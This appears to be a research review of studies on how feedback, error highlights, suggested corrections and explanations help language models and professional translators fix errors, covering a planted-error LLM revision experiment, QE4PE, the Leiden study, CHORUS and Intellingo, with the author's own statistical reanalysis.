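The researchers took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and assumed that OpenAI's o3 had answered them correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with one error. It swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a related one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive users loses the condition that limits it to them, so it would delete every user.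 People checked 64 of the faulty answers and found 92% of them clearly wrong.

For each error, Gemini also wrote three short messages in the style of an impatient user. The first gives the fix, such as "You forgot to import json." The second describes only the problem, such as "Seems like a step is missing." The third indicates only that the answer is wrong, such as "Doesn't work." In the terms used for translation, these are roughly a suggested correction, a very brief explanation and a verdict.

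Gemini 3 Flash, called the large model here, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, then revised the answers. In a further condition, they had to improve the answer without feedback or being told that it contained an error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the message with the fix and decided whether each revision had resolved the error. A sample of its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

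| Feedback | Errors resolved, large model | Errors resolved, small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For the small model, the paper's main text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, but two of its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The tables' figures are more trustworthy because they equal the averages of the paper's separate results for the four kinds of error. The large model's figures are the same in the text and the tables. With 250 creative-writing requests added, the large model rises from 77.1% to 96.9% and the small one from 40.4% to 76.7%, but many of the errors planted in the creative texts weren't really errors.

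Stating the problem gave the large model about 70% of the improvement it got from being told the fix (6.5 of 9.3 points). For the small model, the share was about 53% (16.7 of 31.6 points). A description of the error is therefore a better substitute for the fix when the model is more capable. Even when the small model was told exactly what to change, it failed on almost a fifth of the errors.

These shares are rough. The researchers tested the two weaker messages on only 400 answers per model, compared with 2,000 for the other two rows. For the large model, the 2.8-point difference between stating the problem and stating the fix is only about two standard errors (author's calculation, treating the answers as independent). In a separate set of figures in an appendix, the large model starts lower, at 81.7% without feedback, and reaches 84.9% when told that the answer was wrong and 90.9% when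 told what the problem was. The order is the same, and the benefit of knowing the problem is larger.

The advantage of a description over a bare verdict is less certain than it appears in the table. It is 3.1 points for the large model and 6.4 for the small one, or about 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors by the same rough calculation, so either difference could be due to chance. As with xTower, the experiment also doesn't compare an explanation with a highlighted error span alone. A message such as "Check your if statement" gives the model both the location and the kind of error, and the location alone might have been enough.

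A third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, does not fit neatly into the division between capable and weak correctors. In a smaller sample, it resolved 48.5% of the errors without feedback, about the same as Qwen, but only 54.7% with feedback. A model's ability to find errors by itself apparently does little to predict how well it uses a correction it is given.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. The large model resolved 70% of the complaints without seeing them and 89% after seeing them. The small model resolved 26% without seeing them and 53% after. These figures deserve less weight because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24) and the right answers were unknown. The test was also whether the revision did what the user had asked, which puts a model that hasn't seen the request at a disadvantage.

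### What carries over to human editors

The results on planted errors make it unlikely that explanations without a fix contain too little information to act on. With messages of a few words, much shorter than xTower's explanations, a good model resolved most of the errors that it could resolve when given the fix. If people do worse with a full paragraph, missing information is probably not the main reason, at least when they know the subject well.

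By analogy, the lower guidance ratings for xTower's explanations should matter less for professional translators, who resemble the large model, than for learners, who are more like the small one. This is only a prediction, and Wang and Wu's result suggests an exception, because a professional who has never worked for a company doesn't know its terms either.

The percentages don't apply to people. The models read every message and rewrote the answer each time, whereas people skip explanations, get tired and have deadlines. None of the experiments measured how long a person would take to read the explanation. An editor who understands the error can also open a dictionary or ask a colleague, which these models couldn't do.

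The feedback on the planted errors was also unusually good. The model that wrote it had planted the errors and had the correct answers, so its feedback was nearly always accurate. By contrast, about 41% of xTower's explanations in the qualitative analysis were poor. An experiment with only accurate feedback can't measure how often a corrector would follow bad advice, and Sharma's results suggest that the damage from bad advice can outweigh the benefit of feedback.

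### A judge that prefers the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined why earlier research had found user feedback of little use. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro two revisions of the same answer, one made with the fix and one made without feedback, and asked which was better. This time they did not give it the fix. For the large model's revisions, it chose the version made without feedback in 37.8% of cases, the version made with feedback in 27.2%, and a tie in the rest.

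That could be reasonable, since both versions had often fixed the error and the one made without feedback might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at just the cases where only the version made with feedback had fixed the error.

| Revisions by | Cases | Judge preferred the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 574 | 80.8% |
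| Large model, real conversations | 215 | 34.0% |
| Small model, real conversations | 274 | 54.0% |

In the real conversations, the judge chose the large model's uncorrected version in 62.8% of cases, but agreement with human annotators was poor, so it is doubtful that all of those versions were uncorrected. The planted errors are better evidence, and the judge failed to choose the corrected version for almost half of them.

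The researchers' explanation is that models struggle to judge revisions of errors they can't fix themselves. As evidence, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model. It chose the corrected version in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. They also found that revisions made without feedback had more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

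The second explanation probably accounts for more of the failures than the paper's title implies. When shown an original answer next to its corrupted copy, the judge preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. Even if all its mistakes in that comparison had fallen among the 205 difficult cases, it would still have got at least three quarters of those cases right (author's calculation). So the judge could usually recognise the error when the two texts were otherwise identical. It did much worse when they also differed in wording and layout.

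Whether people would make the same mistake is unknown. The researchers didn't ask annotators to compare the pairs, because a small trial showed that the answers were too long and specialised for them to track every detail.

The finding casts doubt on any experiment that measures the value of an explanation by the overall quality of the result. COMET is also a model that gives one score to a whole text. If an explanation helps correct a single wrong number, a version that keeps the error but reads more smoothly may still get a higher score. Sharma's system may have corrected more or fewer errors than its average score suggests, and only a count of the errors would show which.

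## Professional translators editing with highlighted errors: the QE4PE study

Judging what an explanation adds for human editors requires knowing how well they edit when shown only where an error is. Sarti and colleagues tested this in QE4PE (Quality Estimation for Post-Editing) by giving professional translators highlights and no other help.

### Earlier studies of highlights

*Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* (Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues, 2021) reviews several studies that gave editors a quality estimate for each whole sentence. In one, coloured labels saved time only on sentences of 5 to 20 words that needed more than slight correction. Another, with 20 professional translators, found that editors should see which words were doubtful as well as a percentage for each sentence.

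Shenoy and colleagues then tried marking words. Seventeen translators edited 32 German translations of Wikipedia text, with the words coloured by either a real system or a simulated better one. The real system had an F1 of 63.5%. To simulate systems at 75, 85 and 95%, the researchers took the correct labels and flipped some of them, most often for nouns, which real systems get wrong most. They concluded that highlights start to help at an F1 of about 80%, at a time when the best systems reached 60 to 63%. (These scores aren't comparable with the 13% from the 2025 competition, which used other texts and counted characters.)

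Participants who saw accurate highlights worked faster, and their translations came closer to a reference. But the labels and the reference came from the same dataset, so an editor who followed these highlights would probably move towards the reference even where the machine's wording was acceptable.

If inaccuracy is the only problem with error highlights, highlights based on human editors' work should be useful. QE4PE included such highlights as a best case.

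### Four groups of translators

Two translation companies recruited 42 freelancers for the study, 21 for English to Italian and 21 for English to Dutch. In each language, three edited the texts in advance to supply the human-derived highlights, twelve did the main task, and six later marked the errors that remained in a sample of the results. Meta's translation model NLLB drafted translations of 325 segments, about half from biomedical abstracts and half from social media posts, and all 24 translators in the main task edited the same segments.

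One group saw no highlights. Another saw highlights from XCOMET, the trained system that also supplied error spans to xTower. For a third group, the team measured NLLB's uncertainty by computing each word's probability ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most. The last group saw highlights on the words that the earlier editors had changed, marked as minor errors if two of the three editors had changed them and as major errors if all three had.

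The uncertainty method predicted the earlier editors' changes better than XCOMET did, even though it needs no human annotations. Its average precision, where 1 is a perfect ranking of words, was 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for XCOMET.

Each group had only three translators per language: one fast, one average and one slow, based on their speed in a trial run. This balanced the groups on speed but not on how readily translators change a text. With three people, one heavy editor shifts the average a lot.

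### Finding problems or prompting edits

A translator who changes a highlighted word may have found an error there, or may just have felt obliged to change something. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues compared each group's highlights with the edits of translators who had worked without highlights, a method they call projection. If those translators changed the same words, the highlights mark words that editors would change anyway.

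The table below uses the human-derived highlights for Italian, which covered 15% of the characters, as an example. The paper gives the share of highlighted characters that translators edited and the ratio of that share to the share edited outside the highlights. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share edited outside the highlights, shown in the third row.

| Human-derived highlights, Italian | Translators who saw them | Translators who saw none |
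|---|---|---|
| Highlighted characters edited | 37% | 18% |
| Ratio of inside to outside | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Other characters edited | 8% | 3% |
| Share of all edits that fell inside the highlights | 45% | 55% |

In a text of 1,000 characters, 150 would be highlighted. Translators who saw the highlights changed about 56 of those 150 characters, and translators who didn't see them changed 27. So roughly half of the editing inside the highlights would have happened anyway, and the highlights may have prompted the rest. The highlights did mark real problems, because translators who didn't see them still changed 18% of the characters they covered, compared with only 6% of the characters in randomly placed highlights.

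More surprisingly, translators with highlights also edited more of the text outside them. They changed 68 of the other 850 characters, while those without highlights changed about 26. More than half of the additional editing was therefore outside the highlights (author's calculation). Either the highlights made these translators more critical of the whole text, or these three translators usually edit more than the three they were compared with.

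Dutch translators behaved differently. Those who saw the highlights changed about as much of the highlighted text as those who didn't (26% and 28%), but less of the rest (6% and 11%). Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the languages. The small size of the groups is a simpler explanation. With highlights, the Italian groups edited 12 to 16% of the text and the Dutch groups 9 to 11%, which is not very different. The large difference is between the groups without highlights, where the Italian translators edited 5% and the Dutch 14%, and each of those groups had three people.

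Projection also doesn't show whether a prompted edit improved the translation. If only the translators who saw highlights made an edit, it may be unnecessary, or it may correct an error that the others missed.

### Speed and remaining errors

No kind of highlight made translators reliably faster. Those who were fast in the trial run stayed faster than the others, regardless of highlighting. The paper's text reports that highlights significantly increased the Italian translators' speed, but the coefficients in its appendix, which predict editing time, seem to indicate slower editing.

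After the main task, all the translators edited a few more documents without highlights, so those who had worked with highlights could be compared with themselves. On biomedical texts, two thirds of them had been slower with highlights, taking up to twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds had been faster with highlights, working up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues think that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly rewrite an awkward phrase in a Reddit comment. This explanation is plausible, but the biomedical text without highlights was only 257 words long, so a single difficult term could distort the comparison.

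Annotators' scores for whole segments hardly differed between the groups, but the number of errors remaining in a sample of 148 segments differed greatly.

| Average per translator | No highlights | XCOMET | Model's uncertainty | Earlier editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian: characters edited | 5% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Italian: major errors left (55 in the draft) | 19 | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Dutch: characters edited | 14% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
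| Dutch: major errors left (39 in the draft) | 24 | 30 | 18 | 32 |

The human-derived highlights had the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch, while the uncertainty highlights had the best result in Dutch and the worst in Italian. Italian translators with uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much as those without any highlights, and left more than twice as many major errors. The differences between individual translators may be larger than any effect of the highlights, so these results don't establish that uncertainty highlights do harm in Italian and good in Dutch.

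### The planted errors

The team planted 13 critical errors in the texts before the highlights were made. Translators without highlights edited 44% of these errors, those with XCOMET's or the uncertainty highlights edited 60%, and those with human-derived highlights edited 63%. Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of the errors, but these figures are percentage points, and the relative increase is about 40%.

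This is the study's best evidence that highlights help, but it is weak. Each group had six translators, giving it 78 chances to catch an error. If those chances were independent, the gaps would be 2.1 to 2.4 standard errors (author's calculation). They aren't independent, because some translators catch more errors than others, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The paper counts errors that translators edited, which may include some they changed without correcting.

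Roughly half to two thirds of the improvement came from correcting four corrupted acronyms. All six translators who worked without highlights left the same three of these unchanged. A corrupted acronym is easy to overlook but often easy to correct once noticed, because the editor can check it against the source. For this kind of error, a professional may only need to be shown where it is.

Some of the improvement didn't require a highlight on the error. The earlier editors' highlights missed one of the acronyms in both languages, yet translators who saw those highlights edited it 58% of the time. Another corrupted acronym in the same segment was highlighted in Dutch and edited at the same rate, so people who noticed one probably went on to notice the other.

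Highlights helped less with a missing negation. The source was "No significant differences were found", and the planted error removed the "no" from the translation. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 planted errors, including this one, in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw them changed it, compared with three of the six who saw no highlights. Without the negation, the sentence is still fluent and every word in it is correct, so a translator who checks the highlighted words without rereading the source may decide that the highlight is a false alarm. A short explanation that the source has a negative would have shown that the error was real.

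### What the translators thought of the highlights

After the main task, the 18 translators who had worked with highlights rated statements about the highlights from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fourteen disagreed that the highlights had helped them identify errors they would otherwise have missed, one was neutral, and three agreed, all of them the slow translators in the three Italian groups. The averages below are calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix.

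| | XCOMET | Model's uncertainty | Earlier editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | 62% | 100% | 65% |
| Planted errors edited (44% without highlights) | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| "Useful during editing", mean rating | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| "Helped identify errors I'd have otherwise missed", mean rating | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Of the three groups that saw highlights, the one that edited the most planted errors gave the lowest rating for help in finding errors. Each group had only six people, so their order means little. But all three did better on the planted errors than the translators without highlights, and each group, on average, disagreed that the highlights had shown them anything they would have missed.

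The translators couldn't know whether the highlights helped them, because each edited these texts only once, and someone who corrects a highlighted acronym can't tell whether they would have noticed it without the highlight. The benefit was also too small to notice. An increase of 16 to 19 percentage points on 13 errors is about two more corrected errors per translator, spread over 325 segments.

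In the programming experiment by Moraru and colleagues, people preferred the rewritten error messages but did not repair significantly more programs. In QE4PE, translators disliked the highlights but still edited more of the planted errors. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate how much an aid helps, so the modest guidance ratings for xTower's explanations might be too high or too low to reflect how many errors people would correct with them.

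The low ratings for usefulness are easier to defend, because usefulness depends on the drawbacks of highlighting as well as its benefits. A translator may reasonably feel that two more corrections weren't worth the distraction of highlights on every page, though someone reading a medical abstract with a wrong number in it might disagree.

### Why even human-derived highlights disappointed

This is partly because editors disagree about what needs changing. When the team compared the individual early editors with the consensus of all three, the average precision was only 0.53 for Italian and 0.55 for Dutch, even though each editor had contributed to that consensus. Much editing is a matter of preference, so a highlight can mark a change that two competent editors wanted and a third finds pointless. In a follow-up, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti,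 Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers warn that evaluating error detection against a single annotator is unreliable for similar reasons.

The consensus also missed about a third of the planted errors, presumably because at least two of the three early editors had overlooked them. An editor who finds one serious error outside the highlights has to read everything carefully from then on, so the highlights no longer save any reading. Some translators reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence." Others complained that the highlighted words often weren't mistakes. In a preliminary account of the study, Translated's *Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, one translator remarks that sometimes the whole sentence needed editing, not just the highlighted word. The account also suggests experienced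 professionals may benefit less from such guidance than other users.

Finally, the highlights showed where the early editors had made changes but left out their replacements, which were the most useful thing they had produced. One English post asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and NLLB translated this into Italian as making an extra jump. Some translators used a plain phrase about an extra step, while another found the idiom "fare i salti mortali", literally "to do somersaults", which keeps the image. Highlighting the jump doesn't help a translator get from the plain phrase to the idiom.

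Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested edits that would justify the highlighting, and the 2026 Leiden study gave professional translators suggested corrections. A suggested correction can also explain the error. If the Dutch translators had seen "geen significante verschillen" (no significant differences) next to the highlighted "significante verschillen", they would have known at once what was wrong and how to correct it.

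## Professional translators editing with suggested corrections: the Leiden study

Translators in QE4PE saw where an error might be, but had to find the new wording themselves. *Smarter edits*, a Leiden University study by van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), also suggested corrections. Eight professionals edited machine translations from English into Dutch, sometimes with no aid, sometimes with highlights, and sometimes with highlights and suggested corrections.

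### The four conditions

Each translator edited eight texts of about 200 words: four news articles and four medical abstracts from the QE4PE material. They edited two texts in each of four conditions, and the researchers varied the assignment so that two translators edited each text in each condition. Because everyone worked in all four conditions, one translator who edits heavily distorts the comparison less than in QE4PE, but eight people is still a very small sample.

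| Condition | What the translator saw | System behind it |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The source and the machine translation | None |
| XCOMET highlights | Suspected errors in yellow (minor) or orange (major) | XCOMET |
| xTower highlights | Words that an automatic correction had changed, nearly all in yellow | xTower, used for automatic post-editing |
| xTower suggestions | The same kind of highlights, with a replacement for the marked words | xTower |

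To make the xTower highlights, the researchers had xTower correct the draft and marked the words it changed. This method supplies a replacement for each highlight, but it also marks differences of taste. In an invented example, a Dutch draft says that patients "kregen" (got) a drug, and xTower changes the verb to the more formal "ontvingen" (received). "Kregen" is then highlighted, although nothing is wrong with it.

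In the suggestion condition, translators moved the mouse over a highlight to see the suggested replacement in a black box. They could click the box to accept it, or ignore it and type instead. In all conditions, they were told to make only the edits needed for a correct translation of publishable quality, without spending too long on polishing. They rated the aids after each text and were interviewed at the end. They didn't know that two systems had produced the highlights.

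xTower also writes explanations, as part of the output that Treviso and colleagues designed to guide its corrections, but no condition displayed them. The experiment therefore compares showing the location of an error with showing its correction, and leaves the value of an explanation untested. Universiteit Leiden's *Smarter edits*, the web page for the wider project, does raise the question of how fluent explanations affect translators' confidence in themselves and in the AI. It also announces a second study, with student translators.

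### Speed and quality

None of the aids significantly changed the translators' speed (p = 0.532) or the quality of their edited translations (p = 0.646). These p-values mean that if the aids had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance more than half the time.

The translators' keystrokes didn't change much either (p = 0.803), although accepting a suggestion takes one click. One reason may be that they accepted only 49% of the suggestions on average. They still had to open the box and read the suggestions they rejected, which takes time and saves no typing. The instructions also discouraged unnecessary rewriting, so there may have been little typing to save.

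These results don't rule out an effect of suggestions on speed. If suggestions saved translators 10% of their time on average, and individual savings had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a comparison of two conditions with eight people would miss the saving about six times in ten (author's calculation). A saving of that size would matter to a translation company. The time measurements were also incomplete, because the interface recorded time only while a sentence was open for editing.

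One annotator scored the quality of every sentence from 0 to 100 and marked the remaining errors. Across all conditions, the average score for the medical texts rose from 72 before editing to 87 after. The average for the news texts rose from 61 to 84 according to the paper's table, though its main text gives 66 as the starting score.

After editing, major errors fell from 0.62 to 0.10 per sentence in the news texts and from 0.39 to 0.12 in the medical ones. That left roughly one major error in every ten sentences, so even an excellent aid could have raised the average score only slightly. Minor errors in the news texts hardly changed, going from 1.14 to 1.13 per sentence. That may be because translators had been told not to polish, or because they introduced new minor errors while removing old ones.

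The kind of text seemed to matter more than the kind of aid. Translators spent an average of 69 seconds on a news sentence and 53 on a medical one, even though they rated the medical texts as harder. Van Tellingen and colleagues suggest that medical language is more constrained, so the machine's output is more predictable and needs less correction. In QE4PE, by contrast, translators often spent a long time checking medical terms. But the Leiden study compared medical abstracts with news, while QE4PE compared them with social media posts, and the Leiden study had only four texts of each kind.

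### Planted errors

The researchers also planted critical errors in the drafts. Here the aids appear to have made a large difference.

| | No aid | XCOMET highlights | xTower highlights | xTower suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Count that fits the percentage | 20 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Highlights edited, or suggestions accepted | – | 48% | 53% | 49% |
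| Mean usefulness rating, out of 5 | – | 2.69 | 3.38 | 4.12 |
| Mean accuracy rating, out of 5 | – | 2.75 | 3.50 | 3.75 |

The counts in the second row are reconstructed, because the paper reports the number of errors fixed in each condition out of 128, and those counts don't match its percentages. The 128 is probably the total across all four conditions, with 32 errors in each, since the percentages then correspond exactly to whole numbers of errors.

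If so, translators left 12 critical errors in 16 edited texts without an aid, three with either kind of highlight, and five with suggestions. That is an important improvement for a medical abstract, but surprisingly, the quality scores don't reflect it. Each text has only a couple of planted errors, and one annotator's scores vary for many other reasons, so an average score can easily hide a few corrected negations or numbers.

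Van Tellingen and colleagues report no significance test for the planted errors. If the 32 attempts in each condition were independent, the advantage over no aid would be 2.8 standard errors for either kind of highlight and 2.0 for suggestions (author's calculation). They aren't quite independent, since a careful translator catches more errors in every condition, but each translator also worked without an aid, which makes the comparison fairer. The highlights seem reasonably likely to have helped. The difference between highlights and suggestions is only two errors, which is less than one standard error, so it gives no good reason to think that suggestions made translators worse at fixing critical errors.

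The highlights were also more complete than a real system's would be. The researchers added them by hand where XCOMET or xTower had missed a planted error, so the percentages show how translators respond when every critical error is highlighted.

In QE4PE, XCOMET highlighted only 62% of the planted errors. Suppose it did the same here, and that translators fixed 90.6% of the highlighted errors and 62.5% of the others (their rate without an aid). They would then fix about 80% overall (author's calculation), and the benefit would shrink from 28 percentage points to 17. It could shrink further if the highlights made translators less attentive to the rest of the text.

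The colours may also have helped. The marks added by hand were orange, for major errors, while all the other xTower highlights were yellow. An orange mark in the two xTower conditions therefore always indicated a planted error, and an observant translator might have learned to pay more attention to orange marks. This can't be the whole explanation, because translators fixed just as many errors with XCOMET's highlights, which included other orange marks.

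Marking every error doesn't entirely explain the success either. The uncertainty highlights in QE4PE marked all 13 planted errors, but translators edited only 60% of them. The studies also differed in their errors, drafts and working conditions. The Leiden translators edited eight short texts while sharing their screens in a recorded video call, which probably encouraged them to check each highlight carefully. A freelancer editing 300 sentences alone at home may be less thorough.

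### What the translators thought helped

The translators' opinions didn't match the measurements. Six of the eight thought the suggestions made them faster, but there was no significant difference in speed. Most also said the suggestions, rather than the highlights, helped them find errors, but the translators fixed at least as many planted errors with highlights alone.

This second belief is especially odd because suggestions appeared only where there was a highlight. Translators had to notice the highlight before opening the box, so the suggestion couldn't have drawn their attention to the word, but it could confirm that there was an error. Translators who see a highlight and work out for themselves what is wrong may feel that they found the error, while those who see a suggestion recognize the error as soon as they open the box and may credit the suggestion. This is only a guess, but it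 would also explain why the QE4PE translators denied that highlights had shown them errors they would have missed.

The translators may have felt faster because the suggestions made the task feel easier. In the interviews, four translators said that suggestions reduced their effort, and three said that the suggestions were easy to apply. It's also possible that the translators did work faster and the experiment was too small to detect the gain.

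The highlights were less popular. Three people found them distracting, two thought they disrupted their work and two complained of extra manual effort, perhaps partly because they had to clear the remaining highlights from each sentence. Only two liked working with them, as extra support or a safety net. Seven translators thought the suggestions had influenced their editing choices, and five thought the highlights had. Five felt more confident in their choices with suggestions, and three felt more confident with highlights. Some said that a highlight in a news story on an unfamiliar topic had made them doubt their knowledge.

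The usefulness scores of 2.69 and 3.38 are for the two kinds of highlight, while 4.12 is for the suggestions. The difference between the two highlight scores wasn't significant (p = 0.211). But translators rated xTower's highlights as significantly more accurate than XCOMET's (p = 0.039), and five of the eight said in interviews that they had noticed the difference, though they didn't know its cause.

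However, XCOMET's highlights agreed better than xTower's with the edits translators made unaided. The researchers compared each system's highlights with the words that both unaided translators of a text had edited. Average precision was 0.175 for XCOMET and 0.094 for xTower, compared with 0.51 for a single translator. The researchers had tried xTower's highlights because xTower had scored higher than XCOMET in an earlier test on the QE4PE data, at about 0.31 to 0.20.

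This has several possible explanations. The order may have changed by chance, because agreement with two translators is a noisy measure. Translators may also call a highlight accurate when they can see some improvement to make, even if they would have left the word alone without the highlight. And XCOMET sometimes marked its false alarms in orange, for a major error, whereas xTower's were always yellow, for a minor one. A false alarm is less annoying when it reports only a minor error.

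Translators who accepted more of the suggestions in a text also rated them as more useful, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But accepting a suggestion isn't the same as correcting an error, because many of the suggestions were matters of preference. The correlation also comes from only 16 edited texts, two per translator, and accepting suggestions may well have caused the high ratings rather than the reverse.

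Translators can find suggestions useful even when they reject most of them. They accepted 60% of the suggestions in medical texts and only 37% in news, but rated their usefulness almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.00. (The difference in acceptance wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.) Three translators said the suggestions had helped them think of their own solutions, a benefit that acceptance rates don't measure.

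### When a wrong highlight becomes an optional edit

Van Tellingen and colleagues report in their conclusion that when a wrong highlight came with a suggestion, translators saw it as a matter of preference rather than a distraction. They don't say how often this happened, so it is an observation from a small study. It is still one of the most useful ideas in the paper, because automatic systems produce false alarms.

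In the invented example, a translator who sees "kregen" in yellow has to work out what might be wrong with it. Perhaps the patients didn't get the drug, or the tense is wrong, or the source has a technical term. The translator has to reread the source to check, and finds nothing to correct. If the highlight comes with "ontvingen", the translator can see within a second or two that the suggestion is only a more formal verb, and can accept or ignore it. The highlight is wrong in both cases, but dismissing it takes much less effort when the suggestion is shown.

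The suggestions may also have improved translators' opinion of the highlights. Van Tellingen and colleagues report an average usefulness rating of about 3.25 for highlights across the three conditions that had them. The two without suggestions averaged 2.69 and 3.38, so highlights with suggestions would have averaged about 3.7 (author's calculation). This figure is tentative because the accuracy averages in the same comparison are inconsistent with each other.

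A possible drawback is that translators who come to see highlights as optional may treat a serious error as optional too. A bad suggestion makes this more likely. For example, if the draft has the wrong dose and the suggestion changes only the wording around it, a hurried translator might conclude that the highlight is about style and leave the dose as it is. With a bare highlight, the same translator would have had to look for the problem. This could explain why translators fixed 27 planted errors with suggestions and 29 without, but so could chance. Anyone with the editing logs could check what was suggested for the five errors that translators left in the suggestion condition.

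Rejecting half the suggestions doesn't prove that the translators avoided over-reliance, either. Individual translators accepted between 27% and 77% of suggestions, but these rates don't show who was too trusting or too sceptical without a separate judgment of each suggestion. A translator who accepted 77% could have shown excellent judgment if the suggestions for that text were good.

A suggestion with a short reason might deal with this problem better than a suggestion alone. Translators would be unlikely to mistake "The source has 5 mg" for advice on style, and "more formal" would show them that the change is optional. The Leiden experiment doesn't show whether such labels would work, but translators have asked for something like them. For *CHORUS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six professionals before designing their own editing tool. One of them complained about chatbots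 that rewrite a whole sentence: "I cannot tell if it is fixing terminology or just changing the style".

### A tool that did save time

CHORUS uses seven AI agents, each of which checks one aspect of the translation, such as accuracy, terminology or fluency, so each suggestion roughly indicates the kind of problem it addresses. The tool also recalculates its suggestions after every edit. This might have helped with a problem raised by one translator in the Leiden study, who rated the accuracy of the suggestions as low because they didn't adapt to the rest of the sentence.

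Wang and colleagues tested CHORUS with 30 licensed translators who worked from English into Chinese. Each translator edited some sentences with CHORUS and others with an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.3, available to help. GPT-5.3 also wrote the first drafts in both cases. Translators were 33.8% faster with CHORUS (95% confidence interval roughly 23% to 43%). Translation quality also rose slightly, by 0.015 on COMET.

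This is compatible with the Leiden study, which made a different comparison. Someone using a chatbot has to write a request, read the answer and transfer the useful parts to the translation. CHORUS saves much of that work by showing suggestions next to the draft. Translators who worked without an aid in the Leiden study had none of that work. Wang and colleagues did not test editing without AI help, so editing with suggestions could be much faster than using a chatbot and still no faster than plain post-editing.

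Practice may also matter. The advantage of CHORUS grew as translators worked through the sentences, perhaps partly because the tool learns from their edits and partly because they got used to it. The Leiden translators each edited only about 400 words with suggestions. If people need time to learn when a suggestion is worth opening, such a short study would underestimate the benefit.

CHORUS doesn't settle whether explanations help. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole system, including its interface, and leave tests of the individual parts to future work. They also didn't plant errors or count how many the translators corrected. Participants said that seeing suggestions for one aspect at a time helped them catch issues they might have missed. However, the Leiden translators believed something similar about suggestions, and their results didn't support this.

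### Explanations in two editing tools

TranslationCorrect, the tool by Wasti and colleagues, does show explanations, and it significantly reduced mental demand, physical demand and frustration compared with a spreadsheet. But participants using the spreadsheet had to mark the type of every error by hand in a particular colour and put major errors in bold, so much of the reduction may have come from avoiding this clerical work.

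The comparison with XCOMET's unexplained highlights can't isolate the effect of the explanations either, and its results were mixed. Mental demand was slightly lower with the explained highlights (2.67 versus 2.92), but effort was slightly higher (3.08 versus 2.67). The participants were also students, who may need explanations more than professionals do.

An older experiment kept the suggestions the same and changed only whether the tool explained them. *Intellingo* (Coppers, Van den Bergh and colleagues, 2018) tested a translation tool from before large language models. It offered a machine translation, similar sentences from earlier translations, alternative words and automatic completion. One version also explained the suggestions by showing where each came from, how often the word had occurred there and which parts of an old translation matched the new sentence.

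Twenty-six professionals translated 15 sentences from a medicine leaflet into Dutch with each version. They took an average of 71.3 seconds per sentence without the explanations and 72.5 seconds with them, which isn't a significant difference. The explanations didn't significantly improve their overall experience either. When asked which version had helped them more to improve quality, participants tended to choose the one without explanations, although the suggestions were identical in both.

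Coppers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanations helped translators judge the suggestions. Their evidence is fairly indirect. Participants gave fewer neutral answers about whether the machine translation and the automatic completion improved quality, and those who clicked on words in old translations were more likely to use them afterwards. The researchers didn't measure whether people chose better suggestions or produced better translations. One participant thought the old translations were worse in the version with explanations, perhaps because it displayed low matching scores. This suggests that an explanation can change someone's opinion of a suggestion without helping them judge it better.

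These explanations described where a suggestion came from, not why a word was wrong. Participants also weren't told how to read them, and some noticed no difference between the two versions. But Coppers and colleagues found that translators wanted the extra information only when it helped with the translation and they didn't already know it, and this probably applies to error explanations as well. Several said it could be distracting for basic vocabulary but useful for difficult terms. A professional who sees "geen" suggested where a negation is missing probably doesn't need a paragraph on negation, but might be glad of a sentence on why one of two similar drug names is wrong.

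## Users who cannot read the translation they must judge

Professional translators can check a doubtful suggestion against the source, and those in the Leiden study rejected about half of the suggestions they saw. Many people who use machine translation can't check it this way because they know only one of the two languages. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, gave four kinds of help to English speakers who had to judge Spanish translations.

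### Deciding whether to share a translation

The 73 participants imagined they were reading official COVID-19 guidance in 2020 and wanted to pass it on to a neighbour who spoke only Spanish. All of them read English fluently, and none claimed to read more than very simple Spanish. They each saw 20 translations, of which bilingual annotators had judged ten safe and ten in need of review. For each translation, participants chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence. They then saw an aid and answered again. One participant failed the attention checks, which left 18 people for each aid.

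The participants only made decisions. Nobody corrected a translation, so the study can't show whether an explanation helps people fix errors.

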